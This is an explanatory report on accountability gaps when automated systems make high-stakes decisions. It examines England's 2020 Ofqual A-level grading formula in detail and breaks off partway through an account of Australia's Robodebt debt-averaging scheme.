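# Accountability when automated systems make high-stakes decisions and fail

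## What is an accountability gap, and when has a machine made the decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to produce an output that settles the decision in practice. Welfare agencies use it to calculate benefits, insurers to assess claims, police forces to pick out people for attention, and employers to sort job applicants. In England in 2020, the exams regulator used a formula to set pupils' grades after the government cancelled the exams. Many of these systems are simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests, and one that refuses someone a pension may need only a few lines of arithmetic.

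An accountability gap exists when a decision does harm and nobody has to explain it, correct it or bear a consequence. Somebody would normally have to explain and correct an official's bad decision, but paper bureaucracies had such gaps too. Software makes them more likely, partly because more organisations contribute to each decision and partly because a fault in a program recurs in a way that a clerk's mistake does not.

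### From a fixed rule to a language model

The simplest systems apply a fixed rule that somebody has written, such as "refuse if savings exceed £10,000", to every claim. Anyone who can see the code can tell why a claim was refused.

To build a statistical model, an analyst picks some measurements from past records, estimates how closely each one was associated with an outcome, and turns the estimates into a formula that gives each new person a score. In machine learning, the computer does more of that work. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) borrows a definition of machine learning as "an automated process of discovering correlations" in a dataset, often to make predictions. The two methods overlap, and textbooks on both include the same regression formulas.

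A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is also made with machine learning. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Staff can then tell it in ordinary words to summarise a file, sort letters or recommend an outcome, although developers did not build it specifically for these tasks.

Knowing where a system's policy came from helps in tracing a fault. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, distinguish "top down" systems, in which programmers translate an existing policy into code, from "bottom up" systems, in which the policy emerges from data. Top-down systems fail when programmers mistranslate the policy, or when a vague legal term has no exact equivalent in code. Bottom-up systems fail when the data reflect old prejudices, or when the system learns a correlation that makes no sense.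 A lawyer can compare a mistranslated rule with the statute and identify the wrong line, but a learned pattern may have no such line. Even for top-down systems, where faults are easier to trace, Albiston and colleagues remark that there is no "code court" to rule on whether a program implements the law correctly.

### From a recommendation to a decision that no person sees

Some software only makes recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, give the example of a recruitment system that proposes a candidate for people to evaluate. If an organisation applies such recommendations automatically, according to the guidelines, "they become decisions".

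Many real decisions are made partly by a machine and partly by a person. A human in the loop is a person who must approve each output before it takes effect. That person's presence means little without override, the power to replace the system's output with a different decision. If the person lacks the time, information or authority to change the output, their approval is nominal review, and it is fair to say that the machine made the decision, even if a person signed it.

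Laws differ on how much a tool must influence a decision before they cover it. New York City's Local Law 144 governs software for hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it covers a tool if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is broader, covering technology that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent, the New York test, on a plain reading, does not cover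 the score, because the interview counts for more. Colorado's test would cover it if the score changed who got the job.

Neither test works well for software that shapes what the human reads. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a participant in the British public-sector interviews described a social worker who had Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". The social worker caught the error when she read it, but the participant said the client might otherwise not have received the right care plan. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it shows how a tool can nearly determine the outcome of a case without recommending anything. Colorado's law excludes administrative tools that only summarise or organise information for human review.

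The same statute gives more guidance on what a real review involves. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, have enough information to understand the output, consider the primary evidence, and not simply defer to the machine. A review that meets few of these requirements is hard to tell apart from full automation. Even reviewers with the formal power to change a decision may still defer to the machine. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it fails to flag.

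### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to check than the everyday sense, in which an accountable agency is a well-behaved one. His companion article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls the everyday sense "accountability as a virtue" and the narrower one "accountability as a mechanism".

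The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, and the forum questions the account and then passes judgment. Consequences range from a fine to a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone, but parliament can put pressure on the minister afterwards.

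Publishing information does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. Still, a forum needs to know that a system exists before it can ask about it. *Government automated-decision-making*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports roughly 80 active public registers of government algorithms worldwide and describes most of them as sparse. New York State's comptroller found in 2026 that New York City had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*. Control also differs from accountability. A minister who orders an agency to use a system is directing the agency in advance, whereas accountability comes after the fact.

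Bovens's pair of actor and forum leaves out the person whom the decision hurt. An agency could satisfy its auditor completely while that person hears nothing. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm.

Accountability differs from three related ideas. Moral responsibility concerns whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain harms caused by machines, a claim known as the responsibility gap. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Recourse is a person's means of getting a decision explained, reviewed or reversed, or of being compensated for it.

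In practice, accountability, compensation and recourse do not always occur together. Suppose a program wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit. If the agency quietly restores it when she complains, she has had recourse, but nobody has accounted for the mistake. If the agency's insurer pays her a confidential settlement, the public learns nothing. A parliamentary committee might question the agency's director in public and force a resignation while the woman's rent is still unpaid. The ideas overlap, however, since a court that hears her claim for damages is also a forum in Bovens's sense.

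### The chain of actors

A minister or executive at the top of the usual chain commissions the system, sets its purpose and pays for it. The developer is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. The deployer may have a staff reviewer who sees individual outputs. The person the decision is about is at the end of the chain and usually knows least about how the process works.

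One organisation can have several of these roles. Yorke (2026) points out in *Beyond accuracy* that a public body which builds a classifier on a model it bought may count as the "provider" under the AI Act, which is roughly what this report calls the developer. A hospital or council that thinks of itself as only a customer may therefore have the provider's heavier duties.

Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and an organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by holding the organisation as a whole to account, or by making the person at the top answer for everyone below. It can also judge each individual by their own contribution, which is the fairest course but also the slowest.

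Software increases the number of people involved in a decision and divides the relevant knowledge among them. The developer knows how the model works but may never see a case, while the reviewer who sees the cases does not see how the model works. Sometimes the deployer cannot supply the missing knowledge either. Yorke notes that the British government's template for publishing details of its algorithms lets bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. Each party then has a plausible reason to blame another. The developer can say the customer misused the product, the deployer can say it relied on the vendor, and the reviewer can say the score looked normal.

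### What "unregulated" means

Critics often call automated decisions unregulated. The word covers three situations with different remedies.

Sometimes no rule exists, or none that applies yet. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI statute that required risk management and impact assessments (written analyses, made before a system is used, of whom it could harm and how). The legislature repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. A narrower replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by the company xAI could delay it. In the European Union, the rules for a list of "high-risk" uses will now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The regulation that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key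 Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Euronews (2025) listed evaluating school exams and analysing CVs and loan applications among the uses affected. A complete absence of law is less common than the word "gap" suggests, because general statutes against discrimination also cover decisions made with software.

In other cases a rule exists but exempts the system. The AI Act applies only to "AI systems", and the European Commission's guidelines exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. They also exclude some simple prediction methods, such as forecasting from an average. A hand-written benefits formula could therefore refuse thousands of people without coming under the Act, though the effect on them would be the same if machine learning had been used. An "expert system" that reasons from doctors' encoded knowledge does count as AI, although it hasn't learned from data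 either. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. Colorado's new law similarly excludes spreadsheets without machine learning and certain uses of software to prevent fraud.

The remaining possibility is that a rule exists but nobody enforces it. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias and candidates have been notified. According to DLA Piper, state auditors examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The state auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never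 reached the right department, so a job applicant may well have had no way to get the law enforced.

### A thousand clerks and one faulty rule

An invented example shows why software errors need different treatment from clerical errors. A benefits office has 100,000 claimants, all entitled to a monthly payment. A thousand clerks handle 100 files each, and every month each clerk wrongly refuses two through tiredness or misreading. That makes 2,000 wrongful refusals a month, an error rate of 2 per cent.

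The office then replaces the clerks with a program. One fixed rule requires the name on the claim to match the name in the tax records character for character, but the tax records leave out hyphens. Two per cent of claimants have hyphenated surnames. Like the clerks, the program refuses 2,000 people a month, so a report on its accuracy would show no change.

The difference shows over several months. If files reach the clerks at random and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a claimant is wrongly refused three months running is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million, which is about one person in the whole 100,000. The program refuses the same 2,000 people all three times. Applying again will probably help someone a clerk wrongly refused, who has a 98 per cent chance of a correct answer the next month, but it won't help Ms Smith-Jones, because the program will apply the same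 rule to her name until somebody changes it.

Software errors can be easier to correct than human ones. Once somebody notices the hyphen problem, a programmer can fix it for all future cases in an afternoon, and the office can list everyone it wronged. A memo could not do the same for the errors of a thousand tired clerks. Clerks can also all make the same mistake, for instance by following the same incorrect manual, but then a thousand people are looking at the files and have some chance of noticing.

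Language models can make both scattered and consistent errors in the same task. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Over five runs of an identical set-up, 65 questions changed topic at least once, much like the clerks' scattered slips. Across eight variations of the set-up, GPT-4o gave 191 questions the same label every time, but human coders had chosen a different one. The human coders may have been wrong about some of these, but comparing the variations with one another would not have revealed any errors among the 191.

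### Three questions for any failure

A good reply to the question "Who had to answer?" names an actor, a forum with the power to question that actor, and a consequence that somebody could impose.

A right to apply again would help the person the clerk harmed, but Ms Smith-Jones needs access to someone who can examine the rule itself.

To stop a faulty system, someone must know that its outputs are wrong and have the authority to halt them. In a long chain of responsibility, one person often has the knowledge and another has the authority. For example, a reviewer who sees ten people with hyphenated names refused in a week cannot change the code, and the minister who could order a halt has never seen a case file.

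## How did a formula set exam grades in England in 2020, and who answered for it?

A levels are the exams that pupils in England usually take at 18. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and most university offers depend on them. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a formula to produce grades without them. Pupils got their results on 13 August. On 17 August, after days of protest, the government and Ofqual dropped the formula and let pupils have the grades their teachers had estimated.

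The formula was an old-fashioned statistical model that used no machine learning. A person with the data, a spreadsheet and enough time could have worked out any school's grades.

### The minister's direction

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs on 2 September 2020 that Ofqual had not wanted to calculate grades (transcript in House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). Its first choice was to hold the exams with pupils spaced apart, and its second was to delay them. Calculated grades were the worst case, and Ofqual thought the government should then at least consider a certificate from teachers instead of an imitation exam grade. Julie Swan, one of Ofqual's directors, told the same hearing that Ofqual had advised on 16 March that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to adjust teachers' estimates in a way that was fair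 to every student. On 18 March, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced that exams were cancelled and grades would be calculated instead. Taylor said Williamson had not consulted Ofqual further before the announcement.

At the end of March, Williamson issued a formal direction. According to Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the direction mainly required that overall results stay similar to those of earlier years as far as possible. This requirement shaped what followed more than any detail of the mathematics, because if teachers propose more A grades than the national total allows, somebody has to lower some of them, whatever the method.

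Ofqual asked schools to judge the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject's exam, and to rank all their pupils taking that subject. It wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades. Schools sent in more than five million grades and rank positions in June.

### How the formula worked

For each subject in each school, the exam boards calculated P, the share of pupils who should get a given grade or better:

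P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade or better in the subject over recent years (three, for A levels).

The terms q and p come from a national table. To build it, statisticians sorted past students into ten bands by their results at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16, and counted how many in each band later got each A-level grade. In the sample table that Ofqual printed, 36.1 per cent of the top band got an A*, against 0.5 per cent of the fifth band. They applied the table to the 2020 class to get q, the share who would reach a given grade if they did as well as similar pupils nationally, and to the school's earlier pupils to get p. The difference, q − p, measures how much stronger or weaker the 2020 class looked than the earlier ones.

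The last term, r, allows for missing records. The boards calculated the share of current pupils whose GCSE results they could find, did the same for past pupils, and set r to the lower share. The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p), so if r is zero, the school gets its old results again.

An invented class of 20 illustrates the calculation. In the past, 10 per cent of the school's pupils got an A* in the subject, so C = 10%. This year's class looks a little stronger, with q = 12% and p = 8%, and r = 0.9. Then P = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × (10% + 12% − 8%) = 1% + 12.6% = 13.6%, or about 2.7 pupils. Three out of 20 is closer to 13.6 per cent than two out of 20, so the boards, which handed out grades in rank order, would give the top three pupils an A*.

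The boards made one last adjustment to bring each subject's national results into line with a national prediction. They turned every pupil's position into an imaginary mark and then moved the grade boundaries. Pupils who had gained from rounding got marks just above a boundary. Ofqual's equation would give the third pupil in the invented class 608 marks on a scale where the A* provisionally starts at 600, so a small rise in the national boundary would turn that A* into an A.

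A pupil's own GCSE results affected their grade only by changing the class's total. In all but small classes, the calculation of P did not use the teacher's estimated grade. The pupil's rank and other people's results counted instead.

The consequences were worst for pupils ranked at the top and bottom of a class. Suppose that nobody at another school got an A* in the subject in three years, and that this year's class of 20 is slightly stronger, with q two points above p and r again 0.9. P is then 1.8 per cent, or about a third of a pupil, so the top-ranked pupil provisionally gets an A, however brilliant. Now suppose that P for grade E is 95 per cent. One pupil must then get a U, and it goes to whoever is ranked last, even if the teacher expected a C. Nationally, teachers had predicted a fail for 0.3 per cent of A-level entries, but 1.8 per cent failed under the calculated results. The fail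 rate was higher in 2019, at 2.5 per cent, but those grades were based on exams the pupils had sat.

### Classes too small for the formula

A school's record is a poor guide when it consists of a handful of pupils, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small groups. Popular accounts often give the cut-offs as class sizes of 5 and 15. At the hearing the MP Tom Hunt, too, described a rule for "class sizes below 15". The real rule used a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. If n is the number of pupils this year and m is the number in all the past years of data together, the size that counted was

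H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

When H was below 5, the teachers' grades were used. When it was above 15, the formula alone set the distribution of grades. In between, the boards blended the two, giving the formula more weight as H rose.

If a school enters the same number of pupils every year and has three years of past results, its H is one and a half times its class size. The teachers' grades at such a school stood unaltered only in classes of three or fewer, and had no weight in classes of ten or more. The popular version of the rule would wrongly give them partial weight in a class of 12. If a school had never taught the subject before, it had no past data, so the boards accepted its teachers' grades even for a class of 30.

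Teachers' grades were generous on average, so pupils gained from being in small groups. The effect varied widely by subject. In Latin, 72.4 per cent of schools had few enough pupils taking the subject to keep their teachers' grades outright, and the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, only 9.1 per cent of schools had groups that small, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

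It varied by type of school as well. Ofqual published these shares of A-level entries with an A or A*:

| Type of school or college | 2019 | 2020 formula results | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form, further education or tertiary college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

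Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would be graded more generously. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but rejected the idea as unfair to the pupils in them. Those pupils still had to compete for the same university places as pupils who had benefited from being in small classes.

Taylor insisted at the hearing that the process had reduced private schools' advantage. He was comparing the results with what teachers' grades alone would have produced. His critics were comparing them with the 2019 results, and by that measure private schools' advantage had clearly grown.

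### How accurate was it?

Ofqual tested about a dozen methods, largely by using them to "predict" 2019 grades, which it already had. It reported that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen model put more than 90 per cent of students within one grade of their actual result.

According to a footnote in Ofqual's published summary, this figure excludes schools with fewer than ten entrants in the subject. In the technical report's data tables, which cover all schools, the number of subjects with more than 90 per cent of grades accurate to within one grade falls to 41 of 55. Leaving out the small schools was defensible, since many of them would get their teachers' grades in whole or in part. But "within one grade" is a loose standard. If a student deserved a B, the model's result counts as accurate whether it is an A, a B or a C, and a C can lose that student a university place.

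The figures for exact grades are much lower. With all schools included, the model matched 67.9 per cent of real grades in history, 65.0 per cent in biology and 60.6 per cent in mathematics. In languages, it matched 49.7 per cent in French, 42.1 per cent in German and 26.7 per cent in Italian.

Even these figures overstate the model's accuracy. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so the tests ranked them by their actual exam results. Ofqual acknowledged this condition, describing accuracy as comparable to that of a normal year "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct". The tests therefore measured errors in each school's spread of grades, but not errors in which students received them. For example, if the model correctly predicted three A* grades in a class, the test would always give them to the right students. In live use, a teacher who ranked the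 third and fourth students in the wrong order would give one an A* she would not have earned and deny it to another who would have.

Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, raised this with Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director of research. She agreed that the rankings must contain some error, but said that teachers are "extremely good" at ranking and that nobody could measure the error without a standardised test. Her point is fair, but it also means that nobody knows how accurate the 2020 grades were, though they were very probably less accurate than the tests suggested.

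Ofqual's better defence was that ordinary exam grades are not exact either. Two competent examiners can mark the same essay differently, and Ofqual's earlier research on marking found chances of getting the "right" grade in a similar range. The comparison is useful, but a pupil who doubts an exam grade can ask for a review of the paper, and in 2020 there was no paper to review. Swan said that schools and students had challenged A-level marking 60,000 times the year before.

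### The argument over lowering teachers' grades

Of 718,276 A-level grades, the process left 58.7 per cent as the teachers had proposed and raised 2.2 per cent. It lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. In total, it lowered 39.1 per cent, or about 281,000 grades, including some 25,000 that fell by at least two. Ofqual's summary instead reported that 96.4 per cent of grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. That figure includes grades lowered by one, a drop that could make a pupil miss a university offer.

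There was still a strong case for adjusting teachers' grades. Unadjusted, they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year, and the combined share of A* and A grades from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent. With the formula, the combined share was 27.6 per cent.

Teachers' predictions could be too high overall without any teacher cheating. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. Each can reasonably think of herself as an A student, and an A is the teacher's best guess for each of them. In an ordinary summer, though, 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B, so the predictions would include 200 too many As. No statistic can identify those 200 students, but the formula still had to give some students a lower grade. Taylor thought that roughly a third of students had probably received a grade one higher or one lower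 than they would have got in the exam.

Schools also differed in how generously they graded. Without some adjustment, pupils at cautious schools would have lost out to pupils at generous ones, and Ofqual said the main purpose of the adjustment was fairness between schools.

Ofqual and Halfon used different comparisons to judge bias between social groups. Ofqual compared the calculated grades with those of earlier years and found that the gaps between richer and poorer pupils, and between ethnic groups, had hardly changed. Halfon cited Department for Education figures showing that final grades at C and above had fallen below teachers' grades by 10.42 per cent for pupils from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34 per cent for those from higher ones. Both findings can be true, because teachers' grades were more optimistic for poorer pupils. Those pupils' grades fell further but ended up about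 where such pupils' grades usually do.

Whether that is fair depends on what one thinks of the usual results. Another MP, Ian Mearns, objected that a model built on past results reproduces any injustice in them. Taylor replied that Ofqual's job was to reproduce the most likely exam results, including their inequalities, and that it would have been wrong for a regulator to correct those inequalities. That seems to describe Ofqual's remit correctly, but it does little for a gifted pupil at a school with poor past results. Averages for whole social groups could not show how many such pupils there were.

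### Errors left for the appeals

Meadows said that Ofqual's checks had flagged about 0.2 per cent of results as potentially anomalous, which would be around 1,400 grades if the same share applied to A levels. A typical sign was that a school gave modest estimates overall but rated one student far above the rest.

Ofqual did not correct these grades before publishing them. According to Taylor, its legal advice was that extra rules for such cases would involve arbitrary judgements it could not justify. A valid correction needed a person to review the case, which Ofqual planned to leave to the appeals process. It was working on a scheme for exam boards to get in touch about the most likely cases on results day. But pupils could complain directly to the board only about bias or discrimination. If they thought the formula had produced the wrong grade, their school had to appeal.

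The other safeguard was a set of real exams in the autumn. Taylor said this had looked reasonable in the spring, because universities might hold places open until January. But by July schools had not reopened, and universities had made no arrangements for late entry.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the body that oversees official statistics in the UK, covers all four nations' exam models. It found that regulators had checked results extensively in aggregate, but that there was little human review of individual grades before results day. Newspapers then reported many cases of pupils whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. The review called these concerns predictable and said that checks should have explored such cases. This is its most damaging finding for Ofqual, because it holds even if one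 accepts the formula, the direction and the need to lower grades. Staff could not have reread 718,276 results in a few weeks. They could have managed 1,400, but they had no power to override the grades.

The same week, a legal dispute arose over whether the formula was making decisions on its own. European data protection law, which still applied in Britain, restricted important decisions made by software alone. Ofqual said its model made no such decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part in the process. Campaigners preparing a court case disagreed, but the formula was dropped before a judge could rule.

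It is hard to find a human in the loop in how these grades were set. Teachers' rankings determined which pupils came out ahead of others, but teachers ranked them before the calculation and had no say over its result. The exam board officers whom Meadows mentioned at the hearing signed off the requirements for the model, not individual pupils' grades. A teacher who ranked a pupil last out of 20 was not saying that the pupil would fail. Teachers did estimate each pupil's grade, but in larger classes the formula ignored those estimates.

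### Scotland, Wales and the reversal

Scotland published its results first, on 4 August. Its model gave teachers' estimates more weight than England's did, according to Taylor, but it drew much the same complaints, above all that it had penalised pupils from poor areas. A week later the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades. Wales seemed to have better evidence, because its A-level pupils had sat AS exams the summer before, and these count towards the final grade. But it too switched to teachers' grades, on the same day as England, and so did Northern Ireland.

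Williamson responded to the Scottish reversal by announcing, just before England's results came out, that pupils could appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice papers that schools set during the year. Ofqual warned him that it might not be able to make this work. Few pupils had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions, and some had sat none. Head teachers had also signed a declaration that the estimated grade was the most likely one, so an appeal for anything higher would contradict that declaration.

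According to Taylor, Ofqual agreed criteria for mock appeals with the department and Williamson's office, and put them online at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. That evening Williamson called to say that the criteria did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about ten, and Ofqual took the criteria down. The board could see that mock appeals would give 85 or 90 per cent of pupils their teachers' grades anyway, while a minority would miss out because they had not sat a mock. On Sunday evening it decided that using teachers' grades was the only orderly solution, and this was announced on Monday. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher than their teacher's estimate kept the higher grade.

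GCSE results followed later that week on the same terms. Pearson, the company that runs the vocational qualifications called BTECs, then withdrew its results at 5 p.m. the day before they were due. Halfon said this affected 450,000 students and that they had been an afterthought.

### Who answered

On 26 August Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told a group of schoolchildren that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their results. At the hearing Mearns asked Ofqual when the algorithm had mutated. "I don't believe that the algorithm ever mutated," Meadows replied. She was right, because the exam boards ran the formula that Ofqual had designed, and it kept results close to those of earlier years, as the minister had asked. Johnson blamed the algorithm for choices that people had made and written down.

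Williamson commissioned the system and set its purpose, Ofqual developed it, and the exam boards deployed it. Taylor told the committee that the decisions about the algorithm were entirely Ofqual's. A few minutes later he described the design as "a process of continuous collaboration", overseen by a programme board that included the department and the exam boards. Both statements could be true, but together they show how hard it would be to identify who was responsible for a particular outcome, such as the treatment of a strong pupil in a weak school.

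Ministers had also been warned. Swan listed the March advice, a paper of 1 May for a group of ministers that warned of widespread dissatisfaction, and a briefing for the prime minister's office on 7 August about the risk to outlying students. She also said that Ofqual's staff had met the schools minister every week. The people who knew about the problem were therefore in regular contact with those who could have stopped the process, which is unusual in failures of this kind. They went ahead because, in Swan's words, "the lack of alternative" had been the problem throughout.

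Outsiders had less chance to object. The committee had asked Ofqual in July to publish the full model so that others could test it. Ofqual released a general description but withheld the algebra and the definition of a small class until results day, saying that some people could otherwise have worked out their grades early. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that professional statisticians had reached limited consensus on the method, though it allowed for the shortage of time.

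The hearing came close to accountability in Bovens's sense. Halfon summed up Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". Taylor apologised to students and parents, and accepted a share of the responsibility. He mainly argued that a better algorithm would not have helped. The fundamental mistake, he said, was "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public", because pupils had no chance to influence their own results. The experience of the other three nations supports his argument, but it does not excuse the lack of any way to correct the worst individual grades before pupils received them.

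Taylor also said Ofqual could refuse a ministerial direction only if it flatly contradicted the regulator's legal duties. Those duties included maintaining standards from year to year and commanding public confidence. In 2020 Ofqual could hardly do both, as it had told ministers in March. Halfon wondered how independent a regulator could be if it took down its statement after a call from the minister. He was equally annoyed that Ofqual had referred journalists to the department during the crisis. Taylor answered that speaking while the two bodies disagreed would only have added to the confusion.

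Officials faced most of the consequences. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned in late August, before the hearing, and her temporary successor, Glenys Stacey, could not speak for decisions she had not made. The government also removed Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the education department. Williamson had set the aim, cancelled the exams and overruled Ofqual's advice on mocks, so he was the clearest candidate to answer for everyone below him, but he kept his job for another year.

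The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the episode to draw lessons, and expressly declined to rule on whether any of the regulators had performed well or badly. It found that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity. It recommended that whenever a public body uses a model, the roles of the commissioner, typically a minister, and of the developer should be clear. It also said that its findings applied to all data-driven methods, whatever they were called. That is surely right for the pupils, since a neural network with the same inputs and target would have left them no better off. But the formula's simplicity helped afterwards, because critics could see from a page of algebra why the best pupil in a class had lost a grade.

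The return to teachers' grades gave most pupils what they wanted but put others at a disadvantage. Some schools had held their estimates down to match previous years. One MP, David Simmonds, quoted a teacher who had been told that only one student could have an A* because only one had got it the year before. Swan said that Ofqual's guidance contained no such rule, though it had suggested past results as a check. Pupils at those schools were competing with pupils whose teachers had been more optimistic, and they could not appeal simply because they disagreed with a teacher's judgement. Private candidates who had no school to support a grade received none and had to wait for the autumn exams. By September, Simmonds said, he was getting many more complaints about the reversal than about the original results.

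## What happened when governments let software accuse people of owing money?

England's calculated grades lasted four days, but welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money for years, often from people who could not find out how the agencies had calculated the sums. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system applied fixed rules written by people. The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to choose which parents' files to check, but the debts resulted from a harsh reading of the law and the conduct of officials.

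### How averaging invents a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits office of the Department of Human Services. The tax office had earnings figures from employers, but often only yearly totals. From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the department divided these totals evenly among the fortnights and compared the results with what people had reported. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce someone's benefit, and they could not explain the difference, the department demanded money back.

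Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefit for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. In this example, the rates are invented: the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. She has no income while out of work, so she is entitled to the A$500 she receives and owes nothing. But the program uses the averaged income, which would entitle her to only A$50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

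Averaging works for people on steady pay but goes wrong for people with irregular work, usually by overstating what they owe, because they claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn less than their average. The result also depended on the dates employers supplied. If the woman's employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the program would have spread her A$26,000 over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give any period more precise than the financial year.

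The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the program as "a system of business rules" that could take only predefined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The program did not use machine learning.

### The compliance officer and the burden of proof

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints the commission's overview of what changed. Previously, staff selected about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a likely overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after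 these checks.

Robodebt's planners wanted to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without staff. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission as saying that the online phase, which began in 2016, involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them.

The recipient now had to establish the facts. A letter told her that the tax office's figure differed from hers and that she needed to respond online. If she did not reply, the program averaged her income and issued a debt. If she confirmed the annual total, which might well be correct, the program could average that too, and nobody had warned her of this. To clear herself, she needed payslips or bank statements from as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers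 had gone out of business. Staff had deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

Many people never saw a letter, because the department wrote to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped checking. The department could have expected this, since only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

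A creditor who goes to court normally has to prove the debt, but under Robodebt the Australian government treated a person's failure to disprove a debt as evidence that it existed. Averaged incomes did not give the government a proper legal basis for these debts. Approving the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) called it fundamental that the state have such a basis before it asserts a debt against a citizen.

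### Five years of warnings

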